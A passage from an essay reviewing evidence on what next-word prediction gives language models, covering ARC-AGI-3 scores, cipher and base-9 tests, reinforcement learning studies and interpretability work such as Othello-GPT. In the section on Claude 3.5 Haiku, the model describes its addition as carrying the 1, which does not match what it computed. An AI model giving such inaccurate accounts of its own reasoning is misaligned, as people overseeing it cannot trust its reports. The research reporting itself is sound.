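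Saved reasoning can't be the whole explanation. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning switched off, and it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to save, and the improvement must have come mainly from keeping a usable record of what had happened in the game. The amount of reasoning made little difference with the adapter, where every setting scored above 96%, but with the standard harness scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. One plausible explanation is that extra reasoning partly made up for poor memory by letting the model reconstruct at each move what it had already worked out.

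Within a game, Astra learns from experience about as efficiently as people do, or more so, measured by the number of actions. But the learning is in the saved text and reasoning, and none of it changes the weights. Without that record, Astra loses much of the ability. GPT-4 had the same limitation, though Astra's record is far better. Whether a permanent record would count as "learning from experience" in the sense of the 1994 statement depends on whether a system can still use it after thousands of games, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

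Other systems show a similar gap. In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The highest score with the standard harness was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models are also getting better at deciding what to write down.

### Why ARC Prize does not treat a full score as proof of AGI

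ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove a system had this ability, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. The games are small and follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each has a definite goal, even if the player must discover it. In most human work, such as a nurse's or a shopkeeper's, people have to cope with chance and with other people, and often have to decide what would count as success.

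The claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people also has a problem. ARC Prize counts only the actions within a game, while Chollet's definition also counts prior knowledge and practice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra had played in training.

The worry has some basis, because developers have been able to study the format of ARC-AGI-3 since its release. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though it can't show what Anthropic used. No comparable test has settled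 the question for Astra's 99.9%.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing a new idea instead of discovering a hidden rule.

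## Experiments that separate the effect of next-word prediction from other training

A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures a finished system, which developers build with several kinds of training. To find out how much next-word prediction contributes, some researchers keep the task the same and vary how common the text is. A system that learned by predicting text should do better on likely text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task. Other researchers test a model before and after a further stage of training.

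### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" here means next-word prediction). A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The procedure is the same for every word, so a system that had fully learned it would decode unlikely sentences as well as likely ones.

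The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by using another language model to replace some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and the least likely set by shuffling the words of those altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also checked that the coded versions were about equally improbable in all three sets, so that the sets differed mainly in how probable the answers were. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

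In another test, they changed a single word. When the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". Across many such sentences, it gave the expected word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code}) \propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose a model has only half-learned rot-13, and treats "bjy" as 50 times more likely to be the code for "owl" than for "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" after "a bridge of their". The model will then favor "own" by 20 to 1. Someone who knows the cipher gives "bjy" no chance of being the code for "own", so it doesn't matter which word is more likely in that phrase. The researchers suggest only that GPT-4's errors should look as if it made this calculation, not that it literally does so.

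The choice of cipher mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and at least half with a shift of 13 (rot-13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers). Its accuracy was below 3% for each of the other 22 shifts. It decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it", encoded with a shift of 2, as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It once gave the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy as its answer for a sentence encoded with a shift of 10.

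GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. It had no general trouble with doing things backwards, since it sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). People mention reverse alphabetical order online far less often than alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often.

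Anything that learns from examples, including a person, tends to be better at what it has practised more, so the results for rare ciphers aren't specific to next-word prediction. The "owl" errors are more distinctive, because GPT-4 was using a cipher it knew fairly well and still made errors that brought its output closer to ordinary English. But McCoy and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that had also been trained on human feedback. Their experiments confirm a prediction they derived from next-word prediction, but don't isolate the effect of that stage of training.

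They also asked for the answer directly, because they wanted to compare easy and hard cases rather than find the best GPT-4 could do. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that GPT-4 and other strong models decode shift ciphers much better when prompted to work step by step. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they included instructions for shifting past the end of the alphabet.

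### The same tests on o1

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that even with this training, o1 still showed the same effects, although it performed much better. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. On the least likely answers, o1 did nearly as well as GPT-4 had done on ordinary sentences.

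In the initial tests, o1 showed almost no gap between common and rare versions of a task. GPT-4 had combined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76% of the time and the second letters 3% of the time, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores that high leave little room for a difference to show, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When the sentences to be decoded were less likely, it did better on text shifted by 13 letters than on text shifted by 12. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for second letters than for first letters, even though it was almost equally accurate on both.

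McCoy and colleagues assume that o1 also had a good deal of next-word training, though OpenAI did not spell this out in its description of the system. They suggest that the bias could enter as o1 writes each step of its reasoning, or when it favours a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible. A model that wrote and ran a short decoding program would avoid the problem. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

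### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers, which they tested in bases other than 10. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the method of addition is the one children learn at school, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, the solver adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89.

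GPT-4 did 1,000 sums in each base. To check whether it understood the instructions, the researchers also asked it which number follows a given one.

| Base | Sums correct, answering directly | Next number correct | Sums correct after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 90% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 91% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 100% | 88.7% |

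GPT-4 mostly understood what base 9 was, so misreading the instruction explains only a little of the drop from 100% to 23.4%. Similarity to base 10 doesn't explain the pattern either, since base 9 is closer to base 10 than bases 8 and 16 are. But bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and appear much more often in text. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the base 9 score to only 38.6%.

The right-hand column deserves more weight than Wu and colleagues give it. They stress that the worked examples narrow the gap without closing it, but a model that had only memorized base-10 sums could hardly get 88.4% in base 9 after seeing 16 examples. GPT-4 had much of the general method but often failed to apply it without examples. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that models that do well on the ordinary version of a task tend to do better on the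 altered one.

Wu and colleagues also tried a harder version of Bubeck's drawing test, asking GPT-4 for code that draws objects upside down without using a built-in rotation command. Human judges accepted 82% of its upright drawings and 57% of its upside-down ones. A house came out the right way up, and the unicorn was barely recognisable. If GPT-4 had a full concept of how a unicorn is built, as Bubeck inferred from the repaired horn, drawing it upside down should have worsened the result less than it did. People would find the task harder too, though. Wu and colleagues didn't test people and only suppose that they would adapt given enough time.

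Altered tasks can also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes those failures to difficulty with counting, because solving the puzzles requires locating letters by their position in an unfamiliar list. On that account, the models could identify the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions. The objection applies less to base 9, where GPT-4 could usually give the next number.

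Newer models still show the tendency. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in tables and asked questions whose answers had to come from the table. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, read single altered entries as accurately as true ones. When it had to combine entries, its accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on the altered tables than on the originals, and 19 points lower on the longest chains of reasoning. Stronger models handled long chains better but still did worse on the altered tables.

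### GPT-4 before and after human-feedback training

OpenAI made a more direct comparison by giving the multiple-choice parts of its exams to the base model and to the version with human-feedback training. It reports that the base model averaged 73.7% and the other version 74.0%, so almost all of the ability these questions measure must have come from next-word prediction.

Scores on individual exams changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. The score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics. Some of this may be chance, since a ten-point change on a 40-question exam is four questions. OpenAI didn't compare the two versions on essays or other written answers, because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows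 instructions. The result therefore applies to knowing or working out the answers to multiple-choice questions, and doesn't show how much the later training helped with producing a long piece of work.

Training on raters' preferences was also unlikely to add much knowledge of chemistry. Reinforcement learning aimed at correct answers could do more.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

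A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code to see whether it passes tests. No person has to judge the results, so training can use a very large number of attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason that such training became central to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 (a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025) and later reasoning models.

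In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. Each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts get a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone would ever write such a solution in a document, so this is no longer next-word prediction.

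*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 developed self-reflection during this kind of training, including an "aha moment" in its reasoning. The training did not reward self-reflection directly. The formula gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning created a new ability. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore only reinforce a solution that the model has already produced at least once.

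### Does it create ability or draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let models try each problem many times, before and after reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

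$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average success rate over the two problems rises from 16% to 45%.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

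With one attempt the trained model looks almost three times as good, but with 256 the base model solves twice as many problems.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts gradually fell. The base model could also solve nearly every competition problem that its trained counterpart could solve.

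Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 such school mathematics questions that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. In programming tasks, guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made models find good solutions more efficiently without giving them new ways to reason.

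A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) supports this conclusion for a small model. The researchers invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols, so that the model's existing skill would be of limited use. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers trained some copies of the model to work forwards, others to work backwards and others to do either at random. All of them solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies trained on both methods reached at least 95%, because they had learned which method suits which problem. Those trained on only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%. None of these developed the missing method, although the reinforcement learning would have rewarded the correct answers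 it produced.

Reinforcement learning seems to depend on what the model has already learned from text, but it could still add ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that small improvements multiply over a chain of steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training raises each step to 70%, it gets all five right 17% of the time. They trained models only on single steps in made-up systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps.

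Wang and colleagues treat the rise from 0.24% to 17% as a new capability. But by their own formula, the untrained model would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so the ability is better described as rare than absent. Their argument is stronger for longer chains. Over ten steps, the untrained model would have a 0.15% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, and the trained model a 99.9% chance. Calling both models capable would stretch the meaning of the word considerably. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so some cut-off is needed, and much of the dispute is about where to put it.

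Pass@256 is also an odd measure of how useful a system is. One correct answer in 256 from a base model is useful if a program can pick it out, but not if a person has to read them all. A teacher also wouldn't conclude that a student knows how to prove a theorem from one correct proof in 256 tries.

### Longer training, new strategies and combined skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model outperform its base model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled runs did expand the range of problems a model could solve. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then ran three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model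 could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

This is a real gain from very few examples, but reinforcement learning didn't produce it alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't. Training on written solutions normally uses the same loss as next-word prediction, so in both studies the models learned new strategies by predicting well-chosen text. The teacher may have become strong through reinforcement learning, in which case the next model learns the teacher's discoveries from text.

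*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern on a benchmark for diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Fine-tuning on 1,200 worked solutions raised a model's score on the hard questions from about 0.31 to 0.79 out of 1. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after that had no detectable effect on familiar kinds of problem and a very small one on unfamiliar kinds. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, learns from differences in score between attempts at the same question, and the remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt. The whole study cost $8.69 in computing, so it is weak evidence about training runs on the scale of o1.

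Whether models learn to combine skills seems to depend on what they practise. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. By contrast, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so the models had to combine operations from the start. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers, using arrangements of operations that they hadn't met in training.

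Two studies fit that explanation. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of chained problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, compared with practice on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Much of mathematics consists of combining old steps in new ways, though this is a modest kind of novelty.

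### What "trained to predict the next word" still describes in 2026

Developers still start with next-word prediction, and the experiments suggest that it supplies most of the methods that later training selects and improves. Training on worked solutions, including ones that another model wrote, is also next-word prediction, but reinforcement learning isn't, because it rewards a correct solution however improbable that solution would be as ordinary text.

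Describing a system as a next-word predictor is more useful for predicting its mistakes than for setting a limit on what it can do. McCoy and colleagues used this description to predict errors that lean towards likely text, and they found some even in o1. Nobody would have used it to predict that AI systems would solve open mathematical problems, as some have. Those solutions don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because we don't know whether a base model would have reached them once in a million attempts or never. To find out, someone would have to give the base version of a leading model the same problems and a very large number of attempts. The companies that build the strongest models rarely release their base versions, and the models in the experiments by Yue, Cai and Krishnamurthy had at most 32 billion weights.

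## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers who have a model's weights can record what it computes as it produces each token. These records are more direct evidence of how the model works than test scores are. Researchers have mostly used them to study whether next-word prediction gives a network world models or only many associations between words.

### Probes and interventions

A transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other language models, processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often several thousand numbers long, and nobody decides in advance what they mean. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations alone, such as whether a city named in the text is in Europe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies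 each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a probe predicts the fact correctly for new examples, the activations contain information about it.

The network may not use that information, though. Altmeyer and colleagues could extract facts even from random projections, which involve no training. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, then intervene in the trained one. They change its activations partway through the computation and check whether its output changes as expected.

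### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player must therefore know the colours of the discs on the board to work out which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed each game as a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, and included neither the rules nor the fact that the squares form a grid. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a second model without any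 games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The second model's error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe slightly more complex than a linear one misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Next came the intervention. Suppose that E6 holds a white disc and the researchers want the network to continue as if it were black. They nudge the activations $x$ in small steps,

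$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeat this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restores the original disc. The altered board has different legal moves. If the network had ignored the change, its predictions would have contained an average of 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. After the intervention the average was 0.12.

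It also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have learned the moves for those boards from past games, so it must have been using its representation of the board to work out which moves were legal.

Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares, which suggested that the representation was complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A disc's colour therefore depends on both its label and whose turn it is, and a single weighted sum can't combine those two facts. When the labels were changed from black and white to "mine" and "yours", a linear probe was enough, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts its accuracy above 99%. A failed probe may therefore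 mean only that the researchers used the wrong labels.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

### Hidden steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello has one small board and a few rules, so researchers also wanted to look inside a model trained on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced each other, then tested the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

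When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step that it never wrote down, although the researchers also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

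To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to look up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. This method mixes stored facts with calculation and differs from the one taught in schools. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the standard explanation of carrying the 1, which did not match what it had computed.

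### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some critics argue that a system that produces one token at a time can't plan. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by giving Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and having it complete the couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

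The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, with "green" injected after a first line about boxes of books, Claude wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

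This shows that a model that writes one token at a time can still take later words into account when choosing a word. Training on the next token can even encourage looking ahead, because predicting how a line will end helps a network predict its middle. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Claude's training also went beyond next-word prediction.

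Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, addressed that last problem by testing 23 open models, including base models. They had each model write the second line of a couplet, then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. If the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme, the model should often choose a rhyming word even without seeing the first line. Every model, including the base models, did so more often than chance, so next-word prediction produces some of this ability. The effect was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so later training seems to strengthen it.

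Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model usually got "an" right, and did worse when the researchers switched off its "accountant" features. In couplets, even this model mostly wrote the second line with little preparation, then near the end looked back for the rhyme. When the researchers injected a new rhyme, the words before it usually fit it no better than the original words had.

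Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning might encourage it more, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the same practice of supplying the correct words for the failure on their star puzzle.

A third study shows that interventions matter because probes can detect information a model isn't using. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models from three families. They then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, it had almost no effect, because those models kept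 taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line rather than from the line break.

All this planning covers about eight words, to reach a single rhyme. But stacking blocks, which GPT-4 did badly, requires several moves whose effects depend on one another.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

Othello-GPT suggests that accurate prediction can come from an accurate world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can also predict accurately without one. They point out that the usual test, whether a model's next move is legal, can be very easy to pass. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are almost never full.

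They proposed two stricter tests. In the first, which they call compression, a model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. For example, two routes to the same street corner should leave a driver the same onward routes. In the second, called distinction, the two sequences lead to different situations, and the model should recognise continuations that are legal in one but not in the other.

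The researchers trained transformers on directions between points in Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated variations in traffic, and a third from random wandering. The shortest-route model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. The detour columns in the table give the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones.

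| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The training routes had fewer than 100 turns, so a detour rate of 1% means less than one detour per route on average. Even so, these detours made almost a third of the shortest-route model's journeys fail. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-route model's directions and found streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were more than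 occasional slips.

The compression score is strict because a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The random-route model scored only 50%, but it almost always produced valid routes when one turn in ten was a detour. It still did so 74% of the time when three turns in four were random, so its map is usable for many purposes despite its errors.

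The choice of training data mattered a great deal. A network trained only on efficient routes gets little evidence about the streets off them. In Othello, too, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while a version trained on championship games failed them. Human writing resembles the championship games in that people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have said. But it is also far more varied than any set of taxi routes, so it isn't obvious which case is the better guide to a language model.

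### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect.

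To test coherence, the researchers examine how a model learns something new. They briefly train it on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, here the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and repeat this with many such sets. A model that has organised its knowledge around the true state should generalise similarly for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

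They also trained it to predict gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Every sample produced a different formula. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same search found Newton's law each time.

When the researchers trained Othello models to draw the board, the models often drew it wrongly, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task. Vafa and colleagues also cite work that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello network, meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent procedure. This is compatible with Li's intervention, since a collection of local rules can still produce a board that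 the network uses.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore started training with no information about which positions were close together, and by the end it still had only a rough map of space. Without a more accurate map, it couldn't calculate distances or any force that depends on them.

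Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then developed an almost perfect representation of the size and shape of the ellipse, while one given only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. The force result is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the next position from only two nearly amounts to finding the force. The ellipse result weakens the claim that good prediction had no world model behind it, at least for networks trained this way. The network given 100 positions had learned Kepler's model, which also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the force-based model.

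### How complete a world model has to be

The Othello and Manhattan results are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that next-token training can produce a representation of a world and that the network uses it. Vafa's studies show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a complete or consistent representation. A network can therefore use a representation that is incomplete or inconsistent, and the Othello experiments suggest that networks often do.

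It is harder to say which result applies to large language models. The networks that Li's and Vafa's groups trained on games and routes had at most 1.5 billion weights, and each learned only one subject. A model trained on general text has to divide its capacity among many subjects, but its training text also repeats the same facts in many forms. *From Tokens to States* reports that Llama-2 has internal maps of geographic space and calendar time that a linear probe can read. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) cautions that these settings are too complex for researchers to identify exactly which patterns in the data produced the maps.

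Large models can also form a representation without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave open models prompts containing an unfamiliar structure. The models' activations came to reflect the structure's layout, but the models struggled to use that layout to predict the next word or solve a related task.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested the consistency of seven leading models from the outside, by asking each for related probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a witness an 80% chance of being reliable, and gives the witness's claim a 90% chance of being true if the witness is reliable and 40% if not. Its direct estimate of the chance that the claim is true should then be 80%, because $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies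 equivalent to about 2 and 3 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Both have had much more than next-word training, so their consistency can't be credited to next-word prediction alone.

None of these studies gave people the same tests, and people would probably fail some of them. Many people are surprised that Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, which suggests that their mental maps are inconsistent too. Kepler would have failed the test for Newton's law. But a taxi driver who knew the shortest route between almost any two corners in Manhattan would rarely get lost after one wrong turn. The shortest-route model's trouble with detours is therefore a more serious defect than the orbit model's failure to learn Newton's law.

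### What can be inferred about GPT-4

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outsiders can't probe it or change its activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, including Sutskever and Radford, studied its activations for OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a second network, similar in purpose to those Anthropic used on Claude, to break the activations into 16 million features. They aimed to improve the tool, and their work doesn't settle whether GPT-4 has world models or plans ahead.

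GPT-4 very probably has some internal representations of the world, since it is a transformer trained on a huge range of text and researchers have found such representations in several other transformers. It may well look ahead when it writes a rhyme, because that ability grows with size in the model families researchers have studied. How it does this is much less certain and can't be inferred from other models, since Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B are similar in size but handle rhymes differently.

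Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 from the outside, with puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues fixed the whole arrangement, it answered every question correctly. They then gave it pairs of descriptions that left the same arrangements possible. One might put A in seat 1 and B in seat 2, and the other might put B in seat 2 and C in seat 3. Any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other, but GPT-4 treated the two alike in only 21% of pairs. As with the taxi routes, one inconsistent judgement was enough to fail a pair. Even so, a complete model of the puzzle would have passed easily, since there are only six possible arrangements, so GPT-4 must have reached its perfect answers without a complete model of the puzzle.

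## Definitions of AGI and the scores they give GPT-4

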